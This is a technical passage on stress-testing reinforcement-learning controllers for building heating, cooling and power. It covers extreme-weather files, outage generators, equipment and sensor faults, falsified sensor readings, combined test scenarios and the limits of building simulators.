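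The method behind the widely used American TMY3 files compares each candidate month with the long-term record for that month. For each of ten daily weather measures, such as the maximum temperature, it calculates

$$FS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|F_{\text{month}}(x_i) - F_{\text{all}}(x_i)\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the value on day *i*, *n* is the number of days in the month, and $F(x)$ is the share of days with a value of *x* or less, either in the candidate month or in the whole record. A July with the usual mix of hot, mild and cool days scores close to zero. The method then takes a weighted sum of the ten scores, in which solar radiation has half the total weight and the daily maximum temperature only a twentieth.

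A second check rejects whichever of the five best candidate months has the longest run of consecutive warm, cool or dull days. The twelve selected months often come from different years, so engineers smooth a few hours of data at each join.

A July with a ten-day heatwave will probably fail both checks. That is reasonable for an energy estimate, since such a July is not typical. But it means that a typical year leaves out the worst weeks of weather, so running a controller through one doesn't test it under those conditions.

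#### Heatwaves, extreme years and future climates

A heatwave file contains one severe event, either measured or taken from a climate model, with ordinary days before and after it. The tester has to choose what kind of event to use. British engineers check buildings for overheating against three summers: a moderately warm one, one with a short, intense hot spell, and one with a longer but milder spell. Whether the short or the long spell is worse depends on the building. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises by 8 K and stays there. A heavy building with a time constant of 50 hours warms by about 6.1 K in three days and 7.9 K in ten, so it gets hotter in a long heatwave than in a short one. A light building with a time constant of five hours follows each afternoon's peak closely, so a longer spell adds little.

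An extreme-year weather file covers twelve months, taken either from one real year, such as the hottest on record, or from the most extreme months of different years. A real year keeps the natural order of events, while a composite fits more extremes into one simulation. But no place has experienced the composite's twelve months in a row, so testers can't use it to estimate how often failures would occur.

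Both kinds of file usually include nothing more extreme than what has already been measured. In June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above the previous Canadian record. A test set that ended at the old record would not have covered that temperature, so it makes sense to add a few degrees to the hottest measured event.

Future-climate files start from a climate projection. The most common method, called morphing, changes each hour of an existing file:

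$$x' = x + \Delta_m + \alpha_m\,(x - \bar{x}_m)$$

$\Delta_m$ is the projected change in the average for month *m*, $\bar{x}_m$ is the old average, and $\alpha_m$ stretches the differences from it. For a July with an average of 22 °C and a hottest hour of 33 °C, a Δ of 3 K and an α of 0.1 raise the hottest hour to 33 + 3 + 1.1 = 37.1 °C. Morphing keeps the original sequence of days, so a typical-year file with no heatwave becomes a warmer year that still has no heatwave. Files taken directly from a climate model can include new heatwaves, but engineers have to correct the model's local errors first.

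Some systems need to be tested in extremes other than heat. Cold weather drives smoke up a stairwell, as the 55 Pa example showed, so tests of smoke control should include the coldest nights. An isolation room is more sensitive to wind, and an hourly weather file doesn't include gusts.

#### A study of extreme weather

In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to train policies that work well in normal weather and still cope with extremes. They simulated a single-storey, 464-square-metre building in which the policy chose the heating and cooling setpoints every hour. They took normal weather from measurements in Arizona, and created five extreme settings by shifting the averages of temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. These settings were a hot, dry drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave,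 a cold snap and erratic weather.

They compared several ways of choosing the training weather. Plain RL used only the Arizona weather. Domain randomisation drew the five shifts at random for each simulated year. Their own method, ActivePLR, looked for weather in which the policy's estimate of future reward was most uncertain. To measure the uncertainty, it repeated the estimate many times with random parts of the neural network switched off and calculated how much the answers varied. It then adjusted the five shifts to increase that variation, with a penalty for straying far from the Arizona weather. It also went back to earlier settings where the estimate had proved wrong.

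The researchers trained each policy for three million steps, or about 340 simulated years, and repeated each experiment five times. In normal weather, ActivePLR's reward was 9% better than plain RL's and 24% better than a rule-based controller's. Over all six settings, its reward was 3% better than plain RL's, with 15% fewer days of comfort violations. Surprisingly, the policy trained with domain randomisation did worse than plain RL in normal weather and only matched the rule-based controller over the five extremes. Jang and colleagues suspect that much of the random weather was too unrealistic to learn from.

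These numbers are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. If the rewards in the six settings are of similar size, a 9% gain in normal weather and a 3% gain overall imply an average gain of just under 2% in the extremes, where improvement was most needed. The rewards are also averages over a simulated year, and a count of violation days doesn't measure how severe the violations were.

The shifts are a crude model of extreme weather too. A shift that lasts all year warms January as much as July, so the building never goes from normal weather into a sudden heatwave. To test that transition, the tester would have to add a several-day heatwave to an otherwise ordinary summer.

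Jang and colleagues also ran the trained policies in the same simulator with 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones. Plain RL lost 8.5% of its reward and ActivePLR 3.1%. (How accurately a simulator represents extreme weather in the first place is a separate question.)

### Power cuts

CityLearn, the simulator in which McCarthy and colleagues trained their controllers, can generate random power cuts. The generator, described in *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024), is based on two statistics that American utilities report every year. SAIFI is the average number of interruptions per customer per year, not counting momentary ones, and CAIDI is the average time the utility takes to restore power.

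For each day, the generator decides at random whether an outage occurs:

$$P(\text{outage on a given day}) = \frac{\text{SAIFI}}{365}$$

It draws the starting hour uniformly from the 24 hours of the day, and the duration *D* from an exponential distribution with CAIDI as its mean, so that

$$P(D > d) = e^{-d/\text{CAIDI}}$$

The generator merges overlapping outages. Nweye and colleagues call CAIDI the "rate" of the exponential distribution, but anyone who rebuilt the generator that way would get outages averaging a tiny fraction of a minute. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) describes the same generator with CAIDI as the "scale", which gives the right average.

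The generator draws outage lengths from an exponential distribution, which describes routine faults, where a crew drives out and repairs a line, but makes disasters far too rare. If a town has 1.5 interruptions a year with an average length of two hours, the generator produces an outage longer than eight hours about once in 36 years and one longer than a day about once in 100,000 years. Yet in February 2021, many homes in Texas lost power for days during a winter storm. A tester interested in the worst case should add multi-day outages by hand.

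The generator also makes an outage as likely on a mild April day as during a heatwave, because it gives every day the same probability. With five very hot days a year, the example town would have an outage on one of them about once in 49 years. If outages were ten times more likely than average on those days, this would happen about once in five years. A simple fix is to multiply each day's probability by a weight that depends on the weather, scaling the weights to average 1 over the year. This keeps the yearly number of outages the same but puts more of them on dangerous days.

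During an outage, a CityLearn building can use only its own solar panels and stored energy, so the controller's earlier decisions matter a great deal. Nweye and colleagues describe a simulation in which policies managed batteries in 100 Texas homes during summer. The policies charged the batteries from the sun and discharged them in the evening, which cut the neighbourhood's daily peak by 42% on average. The lower peak helps the grid, but a power cut late in the evening would begin with depleted batteries. The tests should therefore include outages that start just after the controller has drained the batteries.

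#### CityLearn's resilience measure

CityLearn reports "one minus thermal resilience", the share of outage time during which the home is too hot or too cold:

$$1 - R = \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{outages}} \mathbb{1}\left(\left|T_t - T_t^{\text{set}}\right| > \Delta\right)$$

Here, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outage steps, $T^{\text{set}}$ is the setpoint and Δ is the permitted deviation. A lower score is better. A companion measure, total unserved energy, is the energy that the building needed but did not get during outages.

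The measure is useful for comparing controllers, but it doesn't reflect how far the home is outside the band, and it excludes the time after the power returns. If a home leaves the band in the last hour of a four-hour outage and takes three more hours to cool down, the measure is 25%, although the occupant spent four hours outside the band. For a frail person in a heatwave, the highest temperature and the total time above a dangerous level would be more informative, both measured from the start of the outage until the home has recovered.

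Data centres need a different power test, one that includes brief dips in the supply. Batteries normally keep the servers running through a dip, but it can stop a chiller, which may need several minutes to restart. The servers keep heating the hall while the cooling is off. A test generator based on the System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) never produces this case, because SAIFI leaves out momentary interruptions.

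### Equipment, loads and the building itself

A chiller trip is an automatic shutdown, usually to protect the machine. A complete test scenario specifies which chiller stops, when, for how long, and whether the controller receives a signal that it has stopped. Without that signal, a policy may keep sending setpoints to the stopped chiller. Partial failures should be tested separately. Wong and colleagues' reward penalised running any number of chillers other than one. If that one chiller loses half its capacity on a hot day, the building may need both chillers, and only a test can show whether a policy trained on that reward would start the second.

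A stuck damper or valve doesn't respond to the controller's commands. Testers can simulate it stuck closed, open and at its last position. In an isolation room, a small loss of exhaust may be enough to cause harm. For example, a 40-cubic-metre room with 12 air changes an hour exhausts 480 cubic metres an hour. If the supply fan delivers 400, the room stays at negative pressure and the other 80 leak in from the corridor. If a stuck damper then cuts the exhaust by 20%, to 384, the supply exceeds the exhaust and air starts to flow out into the corridor.

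Load steps are sudden changes in the heat the building has to remove. In the data hall from the first section, the air needs 4.8 MJ to warm by one kelvin. If a large computing job adds 200 kW of heat and the cooling does not respond, the air warms by 2.5 K a minute, or 12.5 K before a policy with five-minute steps makes its next decision. Racks and floors slow the warming considerably. Tests should also include a sudden drop in load, which can make a chiller switch on and off repeatedly because it cannot reduce its output enough.

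#### Worn insulation and leaky windows

Buildings also change gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro et al., 2026) tested a policy on a simulated house in worse condition than during training. The house had five heated zones, and the simulation used Stockholm's climate. Every half hour, the policy chose the temperature of the water from the heat pump and which floor-heating valves to open.

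The researchers then degraded the house in several ways, separately and together. They made the building materials conduct heat 10 to 20% better and thinned them by 5 to 10%. They also raised air leakage from 0.1 air changes an hour to as much as 0.3, and tried windows that lost up to four times as much heat. Energy use rose in every version. In most versions, rooms were outside their comfort limits by an average of about 0.1 °C, but in a few the average was about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 °C.

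The policy evidently kept heating when the house lost more heat, as it should. But these averages cover every room and every half hour of a four-month season. An average violation of 0.1 °C over 120 days adds up to 288 K h per room, the same as being 4 K too cold for three days. In the study's main comparison, which used randomly changing setpoints and an undamaged house, the same kind of policy had an average violation of 0.30 °C with a standard deviation of 1.09 °C. This spread suggests that violations were uneven, because a quantity that cannot fall below zero has a standard deviation this much larger than its mean only if most values are small and a few are much larger.

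All of these changes were also permanent and, apart from the worst windows, fairly mild. They show how the policy performs in an aged building, but not how it performs when something breaks on a cold night.

The group then ran a policy in a real house near the end of the heating season, from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Violations stayed below 1 °C, but the trial took place in mild, sunny weather in Madrid. It did not include the coldest months, when simulations of the same house had shown the largest violations, with one bedroom falling up to 2 °C below its limit.

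The trial was more useful as a source of new test conditions. The Wi-Fi relays that operated the valves sometimes lost their connection because they sat in a metal cabinet that weakened the signal. A valve could then stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. Occupants changed the setpoint several times in a row because the floor took so long to warm up. After showers, humidity spread through open bathroom doors, an effect the simulation had not included. Each of these problems is minor but could make a more serious fault worse.

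### Sensor faults

A sensor fault changes what the controller receives without changing the building. The four basic kinds have different effects:

| Fault | What the controller receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The true value plus a constant error | A sensor overstates an isolation room's negative pressure by 3 Pa. A controller holding 2.5 Pa then lets air leak out. |
| Drift | An error that grows over time | A carbon dioxide sensor loses 50 parts per million a year and reads 200 too low after four years. |
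| Dropout | No value, or the last value repeated | A temperature reading stays at 24 °C while the cooling fails. |
| Delay | A true value that is out of date | In a data hall warming by 0.2 K a second, a reading one minute old is 12 K too low. |

Repeated values are more dangerous than missing ones, because a frozen reading of 24 °C looks normal. In all of these tests, the tester must score the controller on the true temperature or pressure in the simulator, not the faulty reading. If a sensor reads 2 K too low, the controller can keep the reading at its setpoint all summer while the room is 2 K too warm.

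#### A benchmark for faulty sensors

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a test suite for forecasting models. Its design is also useful for testing controllers. The data come from air-quality monitoring in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. Each model receives the last 96 hours of readings and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours.

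The benchmark corrupts the readings in eight ways. Four change the values through drift, noise, spikes or a weakened signal. Two distort the timing by stretching or compressing part of the record. The last two freeze a sensor's reading or remove its data. Each fault has a severity from 0 to 1. At full severity, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings and spikes reach 7.5. For a temperature sensor with a standard deviation of 2 K, those would be errors of 1.5 K and 15 K.

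For each fault *p*, the benchmark divides the mean squared error with the fault by the error without it, and then takes the worst of the eight ratios:

$$D_w = \max_p \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Windmann and colleagues use the maximum because a low average can hide a severe failure under one fault. The maximum is also preferable when nobody knows how often each fault occurs, because a meaningful average must weight faults by their frequency. A new building has no fault history from which to estimate those frequencies, and weighting all faults equally would be a guess that they are equally common.

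The benchmark only partly follows this logic. It takes the maximum over kinds of fault but averages over severities from 0 to 1 within each kind, so rare but extreme faults can still be hidden. The result also depends on where the designers set the top of each severity scale, and Windmann and colleagues warn that equal severities may not be physically comparable. A building operator could replace the general scales with the error limits in the sensors' data sheets and maintenance records.

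The results show why tests with clean data are not enough. On the traffic data, the model PatchTST had the lowest error with clean readings (0.453, against 0.575 for the model ModernTCN), but ModernTCN had the lower error when each model faced its worst fault. Noise was often the most damaging fault for the air quality and wind turbine data, while frozen or missing readings did the most harm to the traffic forecasts. Training on artificially corrupted data consistently helped with traffic, but on two other datasets it helped in some training runs and hurt in others.

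These faults may rank quite differently for a controller than for a forecasting model, because a controller's wrong action changes the building and therefore the next readings. Random noise tends to average out in a heavy building, whereas a constant bias of 1 K shifts the room temperature by about 1 K for as long as it lasts. Noise could still do harm if it makes a controller switch a chiller on and off. Windmann and colleagues deliberately left out such feedback effects, so their ranking should not determine which faults a building test includes.

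### Falsified readings

Accidental faults are unrelated to the controller's weaknesses, but someone who falsifies readings can choose the errors that do the most harm. A controller that passes a thousand tests with random errors of up to 1 K may still fail when an attacker chooses errors within the same limit. Testers should therefore report results for random and attacker-chosen errors separately.

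*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measured the effects of attacks on a policy that charged and discharged a home battery in CityLearn. The policy received 31 inputs, including weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. In all the experiments, the attacker could change these inputs on their way to the controller but could not change the controller itself. In the strongest version, the attacker could also read the policy's internal parameters. In a weaker version, the attacker had only a record of past inputs and actions.

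Falsified inputs designed only to make the policy choose a different action succeeded at nearly every step but had relatively little effect on electricity use. Inputs designed to make it choose the most harmful action more than tripled electricity use, but the falsification was obvious. A third approach had more than twice the effect of the first with input changes of about the same size. An attacker without access to the policy's parameters could also raise electricity use significantly, but needed larger changes.

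The first of these results shows why the test has to measure what happens to the building. A tester who counted only altered actions would have judged the attack almost completely successful, even though most of the alterations did little harm.

Two other findings could help designers. The attacks did about three-quarters less damage to a policy that chose from a fixed list of charging levels than to one that could choose any level. Falsified readings that looked normal individually were also still recognisable from how much they changed from one step to the next. This suggests a simple check for buildings, since room air rarely warms by several kelvins in five minutes, but an attacker who knows about the check could make the changes more gradual.

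It is uncertain how far the numbers carry over to heating and cooling, because the policy controlled a battery and the harm was extra electricity use rather than overheating. A building's thermal mass would probably dampen the effect of brief false readings, but lasting ones could hold a room at a dangerous temperature. The power grid could also be at risk. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite simulations of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of total demand could set off cascading failures with the right timing. Tests of a widely used controller should therefore measure how electricity demand changes when many buildings receive the same false readings at once.

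### Combining the conditions

Heat, high load and equipment failure tend to occur together because heat contributes to the other two. On a hot day the building needs more cooling, but an air-cooled chiller has less capacity because it releases heat into hotter air. The chiller runs near its limit for hours, which makes a trip more likely. Other buildings also use more air conditioning, which strains the grid. Multiplying the separate probabilities of a heatwave, a trip and a power cut would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of all three occurring together.

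A good way to build combined scenarios is to start with a harmful outcome and ask what would plausibly lead to it:

| System | Conditions to combine | Why they can coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Hottest afternoon, full server load, chiller trip | The chiller has least spare capacity when it works hardest |
| Home in a heatwave | Hot days and nights, evening power cut, empty battery | Cooling strains the grid, and the controller has sold or used the stored energy |
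| Isolation room | Clogged exhaust filter, strong wind, open door | The filter clogs over months, so it is still clogged when the wind rises |
| Smoke control in a stairwell | Very cold night, fire, stuck damper | Cold strengthens the upward flow, and a rarely used damper may have seized unnoticed |

The last two rows are derived from the physics of air and pressure, not from tests of learned controllers in hospitals or smoke-control systems.

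The combination should also include the starting state. Some simulations begin every run at a comfortable temperature, which hides the risks a controller takes before a fault. For instance, if a chiller trips in a run that begins at 24 °C, the TD3 policy in the Sinergym data centre has a margin it normally gives up to save power. It is better to let the controller run for several simulated days before the fault.

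Testers who shift temperature and relative humidity separately, as Jang and colleagues did, may create weather that cannot occur. Air at 45 °C and 80% relative humidity has a dew point of nearly 41 °C, while the highest reliably measured dew points are around 35 °C. A failure in such air is weak evidence that the controller would fail in a real building. Testers can instead copy all the variables from the same measured or simulated event, then raise the temperature by a few degrees while keeping the amount of water in the air realistic.

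Five kinds of weather, three kinds of power supply, six equipment states and five sensor states give 450 scenarios, even before the tester varies the time of the fault. Software testers often start with a set in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once, which here takes no fewer than 30 runs. Such a set can miss failures that need three conditions together, so the tester should add the combinations in the table. An automated search can then explore the rest.

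### Keeping test conditions out of training

A policy can do well in a test because its training included the same events. This is easy to overlook in buildings, since many policies receive the date and hour as inputs. If a weather file always has its hottest week in the middle of July, training can produce a policy that prepares for heat in the middle of July whatever the weather. In the heat-pump study, the hour, day and month were among the inputs that most influenced the policy's actions. Testers can easily check for this by moving a heatwave to June.

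CityLearn's outage generator uses a random seed, so training and testing with the same seed puts the outages at the same hours. A policy could then learn to charge the battery before those outages without getting better at handling others.

Changing the random seed does not always make test conditions different enough from training conditions. Jang and colleagues left their five extreme settings out of training, but training varied the same five averages that defined those settings. The test shows that the policy can handle new combinations of familiar changes, but not whether it can handle a kind of disturbance that training never varied, such as a failed fan. SensorFault-Bench separates training from testing more strictly. Developers may train on seven kinds of fault that differ from the eight in the test, and they must choose between versions of a model using only clean data.

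The tester should set aside whole years of weather data for the test, because setting aside individual days would put one day of a heatwave in training and the next in the test. The tester can also hold back whole places and buildings, as in the Smart Buildings Challenge.

A policy that has never trained on a heatwave is unlikely to handle one well, so developers may want several heatwaves in the training data and different ones in the test. Developers may also use a controller's failures to improve it. Manjavacas and colleagues, for instance, found that humidity and sunshine at the real house differed from their simulation, so they sensibly adjusted the simulation and retrained the policy, which performed better afterwards. But once developers have used a condition in this way, a good result under it is no longer evidence of how the controller will handle unfamiliar conditions. A separate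 group should therefore keep some scenarios secret until the design is final, and replace any that the developers have seen.

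## How far can a building simulator be trusted in extreme conditions?

Testers can't wait for a record heatwave or break a chiller in a working hospital, so they have to run most tests of extreme conditions in simulation. But developers usually check a simulator against measurements from ordinary weeks, when the equipment worked and had capacity to spare. A simulator that predicts temperatures in those weeks to within half a degree can still be far off for the hour after a chiller trips.

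### The main testbeds

A testbed packages a simulator with standard buildings, weather and scores so that researchers can compare controllers. Most testbeds use either EnergyPlus or Modelica. EnergyPlus calculates the heat flows through the walls, windows and air of each zone in steps of a minute or more. Modelica is a language for describing pumps, pipes, valves and rooms as equations. A solver handles all the equations together, so a Modelica model can follow changes that take only seconds.

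*Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas et al., 2024) compares its EnergyPlus testbed with several others. The testbed has 87 ready-made environments based on four buildings and can add random noise to the weather. BOPTEST (Building Optimization Performance Test) uses Modelica and has seven buildings in the version compared. Users of its RL interface cannot change the weather for a given building, so testing a heatwave means altering the underlying model.

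CityLearn simulates groups of buildings and their demand on the power grid. Nweye and colleagues treat each building as a single thermal zone and use a neural network to predict its temperature from recent weather, occupancy, and heating or cooling. Nothing in a network like this forces its predictions to obey conservation of energy. In a power cut during a heatwave, cooling drops to zero, and the network's predictions may be poor if its training data contained few such hours. Since CityLearn is the testbed with a built-in outage generator, its users should check this case against a physical model.

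*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) divides each floor into a two-dimensional grid and calculates how heat spreads between neighbouring cells. A simplified HVAC model adds or removes heat at the cells with air outlets. The designers gave up some accuracy for speed because RL needs a very large number of steps.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) extends a Modelica model of liquid cooling in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Frontier has 25 cooling units, each paired with a cabinet of servers. Some policies set the coolant temperature, the pump flow and the valve for each "blade group", the servers on one branch of the coolant circuit. Others control the cooling towers.

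*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux et al., 2026) uses EnergyPlus to generate 6,000 buildings, from single-zone houses to medium-sized offices with 15 controlled zones. Its policies directly control equipment such as fans and dampers.

| Testbed | What it simulates | Time step | Faults it can represent | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOPTEST | Single buildings with detailed equipment | Set by the user | Stuck actuators, if the tester overwrites the command | Kelvin-hours per zone, air quality, energy, cost |
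| Sinergym | Offices, data centres and other buildings | Set by the user, one minute at the finest | EnergyPlus fault models, such as biased sensors and fouled coils | Reward, energy, comfort violations |
| CityLearn | Groups of single-zone buildings, batteries and vehicles | Usually one hour | Power cuts | Discomfort, unserved energy, peak demand |
| Smart Buildings Control Suite | Office floors as a flat grid | Usually five minutes | Altered readings or commands, which the tester must add | Comfort, energy cost and carbon |
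| LC-Opt | Liquid cooling from servers to cooling towers | Set by the user | Load steps and hot weather; equipment faults need a changed model | Server temperatures, cooling power |
| Building2Building | Thousands of houses and commercial buildings | One minute at the finest | Poor insulation and leaks; EnergyPlus fault models if the tester adds them | Reward relative to a conventional controller |

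None of these testbeds' main measures include the pressure difference between rooms, so a good score in any of them is not evidence that a controller would keep an isolation room or a stairwell safe. Engineers study air movement between rooms with other software, such as CONTAM from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a tester would have to connect the learned controller to such a model.

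### What ordinary data cannot calibrate

Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown parameters until its output matches measurements. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) describes calibrating a grid simulator of the kind in the Smart Buildings suite. The pilot building had two floors, about 6,300 square metres and 127 HVAC devices. One technician set up the simulation from the floor plans and equipment data in under three hours.

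The researchers then took a stretch of *N* recorded observations, started the simulator in the same state as the building, and replayed the real commands for *N* steps. A simple way to score the result is the mean temperature error over all steps and zones:

$$E_N = \frac{1}{NZ}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left|\hat{T}_{k,z} - T_{k,z}\right|$$

Here $\hat{T}_{k,z}$ is the simulated temperature of zone *z* at step *k*, $T_{k,z}$ is the measured temperature, and *Z* is the number of zones. An automatic search looks for the physical parameters that minimize the error. This is a stricter check than predicting one step at a time, because the simulator never receives measurements to correct its earlier mistakes.

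Even so, the recording can only be used to calibrate the model for conditions it contains. Suppose a data hall's cooling plant can remove 1,000 kW but never had to remove more than 800 kW during the recording. A model with a capacity of 1,000 kW and one with 1,200 kW then fit the data equally well. If a heatwave and a heavy computing load raise the demand to 1,100 kW, the 1,200 kW model predicts a steady temperature, while the real plant falls 100 kW short. In the hall from the first section, that shortfall would warm the air by 1.25 K a minute if the air absorbed all the heat. If the racks and floors slowed the warming tenfold, the hall would still warm by 7.5 K in an hour.

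Extreme heat also reduces a chiller's capacity. EnergyPlus calculates this capacity from performance curves fitted to manufacturers' data, and each curve has a permitted temperature range. Above that range, the program normally uses the curve's value at the upper limit. If a curve stops at 46 °C, the simulated chiller has the same capacity at 50 °C as at 46 °C, whereas a real one might lose more capacity or shut down because its refrigerant pressure is too high.

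*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) shows that this also matters outside data centres. It simulates houses in Morocco where one outdoor unit sends refrigerant to several rooms. The researchers warn that their idealised curves omit the manufacturer's limits on heating some rooms while cooling others. A policy could learn to rely on combinations that the real machine does not allow.

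### A hall with a safe average and one overheating rack

EnergyPlus normally treats the air in a zone as well mixed, with one temperature throughout. This simplification is reasonable for estimating energy use, but it leaves out hot spots within the zone.

Imagine a data hall with 100 racks. The cooling units supply air at 20 °C, and the servers warm it by 12 K. Some of the hot exhaust finds its way back to the front of the racks. If a share *f* of the air entering a rack is its own exhaust, the inlet temperature settles at

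$$T_{\text{in}} = T_{\text{supply}} + \frac{f}{1-f}\,\Delta T$$

where Δ*T* is the 12 K rise. For 99 racks, a tenth of the inlet air is exhaust, so their inlets are at 21.3 °C. The last rack is at the end of a row beside a blocked floor vent, and 60% of its inlet air is exhaust. Its inlet reaches 38 °C, well above the 32 °C allowable limit for class A1 servers. The mean over all 100 racks is 21.5 °C, comfortably inside the recommended range and only 0.2 K higher than if the last rack were normal. A tester watching the mean would probably put that difference down to sensor error.

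A learned controller can make such a hot spot worse. Running a fan at 80% speed roughly halves its power use. In a well-mixed model, the controller can compensate for the lower airflow by supplying colder air, so it saves energy without raising the modelled temperature. In the real hall, the servers' fans keep drawing the same amount of air. If the cooling units previously supplied exactly that amount, a fifth of the air entering the racks must now be exhaust, and that exhaust won't be spread evenly.

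Testbeds with more spatial detail help, but they still have limits. The flat grid in the Smart Buildings suite can represent a warm corner but not the difference between the bottom and top of a rack. LC-Opt calculates a separate temperature for each blade group, so a tester can find the hottest one. But its reward adds the blade-group temperatures together, and a supercomputer of Frontier's size has about 10,000 groups. One group running 30 K hotter is penalized no more than 30 groups each running 1 K hotter. LC-Opt also conserves coolant by requiring the valve openings in a cabinet to add up to 1, so simulating a burst hose would need a different model.

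Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates the air's speed and temperature at many thousands of points, can show where exhaust returns to the racks. A single run can take hours, so CFD is impractical for training a policy but can be used to simulate the few worst scenarios.

### Missing interlocks and local controllers

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or stops equipment under certain conditions. For example, a chiller may shut down when water flow is too low, then stay off for several minutes to protect its motor. Many simulations leave such rules out because they rarely affect annual energy use. In a simulated power dip, a chiller without the restart delay turns back on immediately, so the test misses the minutes in which a real hall would overheat.

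The simulated local controllers may also be unrealistic. Their valve loops may track every setpoint perfectly, although real loops can oscillate or suffer the integral windup described in the first section. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* describes policies trained on two BOPTEST systems, some to send setpoints and others to drive the actuators directly. Safety testers could simulate the same fault with both kinds of policy. If only the setpoint policy passes, its result depends on the simulated local loops, and the tester should check those loops against the real ones.

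### Policies that exploit a model's errors

Some simulator errors affect a trained controller more than their average size suggests. The training algorithm searches for actions with a high reward, and an action can get a high reward because the simulator wrongly predicts that it is harmless.

*Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, by Guo, Fu and colleagues, used a detailed Modelica model of one room in Chicago as a "virtual building" and trained policies in three simpler models of it. Every 15 minutes, a policy chose one of 50 fan speeds to cool the room. One of the simpler models used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Trained on a month of data, it had a typical (root-mean-square) error of only 0.94 °C on a test day.

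But this model predicted temperatures that were too low when the fan ran slowly, so the policy trained in it turned the fan down. The model predicted that the room was still below its upper temperature limit when the virtual building was very hot.

The researchers extended the training data to three months and tested the models with fan speeds across the whole range. LightGBM still had the lowest mean error, 1.6 °C, but its largest error was 14.7 °C. A model based on physical heat flows, with three thermal resistances and two heat stores, had a higher mean error of 2.2 °C, but its largest error was only 5.7 °C. The third model, a neural network, had errors of up to 25.4 °C.

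They then ran the policies in the virtual building for a week:

| Where the policy was trained | Final reward, best run | Average reward | Largest violation, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (rule-based control) | −747 | −747 | 2.3 K |
| The virtual building itself | −564 | −557 | 1.0 K |
| Physical model | −692 | −754 | 2.6 K |
| LightGBM | −640 | −1,747 | 1.7 K |
| Neural network | −662 | −1,378 | 2.2 K |

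In their best runs, all the learned policies beat rule-based control. On average, none of the three trained in a simpler model did, and the two trained in purely data-driven models did far worse. The averages cover results during six training runs, so they probably include some partly trained policies. The best runs overstate performance, because the researchers chose them by their reward in the virtual building. A developer with only the simpler model would have had to try the policies on the real equipment to make that choice. For judging safety, the largest violation in the worst run would be more useful than any figure in the table.

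The study used typical weather and included no equipment failures, so the policies exposed this weakness without extreme conditions. Guo and colleagues advise developers to check how the model responds to every action the policy can take, rather than rely on low prediction error alone. This advice also applies to safety tests.

### Columbia's test of mismatched models

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), a study led by Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard at Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports a more reassuring result. The team built four EnergyPlus models of the same residential test house, with different insulation and air leakage. Their heat-loss coefficients (the heat lost per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors) were roughly 30% apart. The team trained policies in these models with deep Q-learning,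 a standard RL method, then ran them in simulation and in the real house.

The policies had learned different strategies, but all of them kept the temperature within ±1 °C of the setpoint, both in simulation and in the real house. The real house stored more heat than it did in the models, so it responded to heating at a different speed.

This is good evidence that a policy for basic temperature control does not need an exact model. The likely reason is feedback. If the house loses more heat than expected, the measured temperature drops and the policy turns the heating up, which works only while the heating has spare capacity.

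Suppose a model of a house loses 200 W per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, while the real house loses 260 W. Both have a 6 kW heater and a setpoint of 20 °C. At 0 °C outside, the model needs 4 kW and the house needs 5.2 kW, so both hold 20 °C. At −10 °C, the model needs exactly 6 kW and still holds 20 °C, but the house needs 7.8 kW. With the heater at full power, the house settles at −10 + 6,000/260 = 13 °C. Feedback corrected for the 30% error in heat loss in mild weather, but now that error makes the predicted indoor temperature 7 K too high. No controller could hold the house at 20 °C indefinitely, but one with an accurate model might have started heating it before the cold arrived.

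The Columbia result therefore does not cover extreme conditions. The laboratory's account does not give the outdoor temperatures or the length of the trial, and it describes no equipment or sensor faults. The laboratory also warns that accuracy may matter more when a controller shifts energy use in time, for instance to avoid high prices. Preheating a home before a power cut is a similar shift. The model underestimated how much heat the house stores, which is the safer error because the real house would cool more slowly than predicted if the heating failed. If a model overestimated stored heat, there would be less time to respond than the simulation predicts.

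An earlier experiment by the same two researchers shows that some modelling errors matter even in ordinary conditions. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained policies in four simplified models of a commercial building in New York State, then tested them for a week in a detailed simulation. The most complete model had separate heat stores for the external walls, roof, floor and internal walls. The policy trained in it followed the required temperature pattern, though less tightly than intended. The three simpler models represented the building's heat storage poorly, and their policies kept the building consistently too cold or too warm.

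Together, the two experiments suggest that omitting a physical process from a model can be harmful even when a moderately wrong parameter is harmless. Most of the errors that matter in a failure are omissions, such as a missing capacity limit or restart delay. According to its *Developing Building Modeling Environments for HVAC Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the laboratory is still studying how much detail a model needs.

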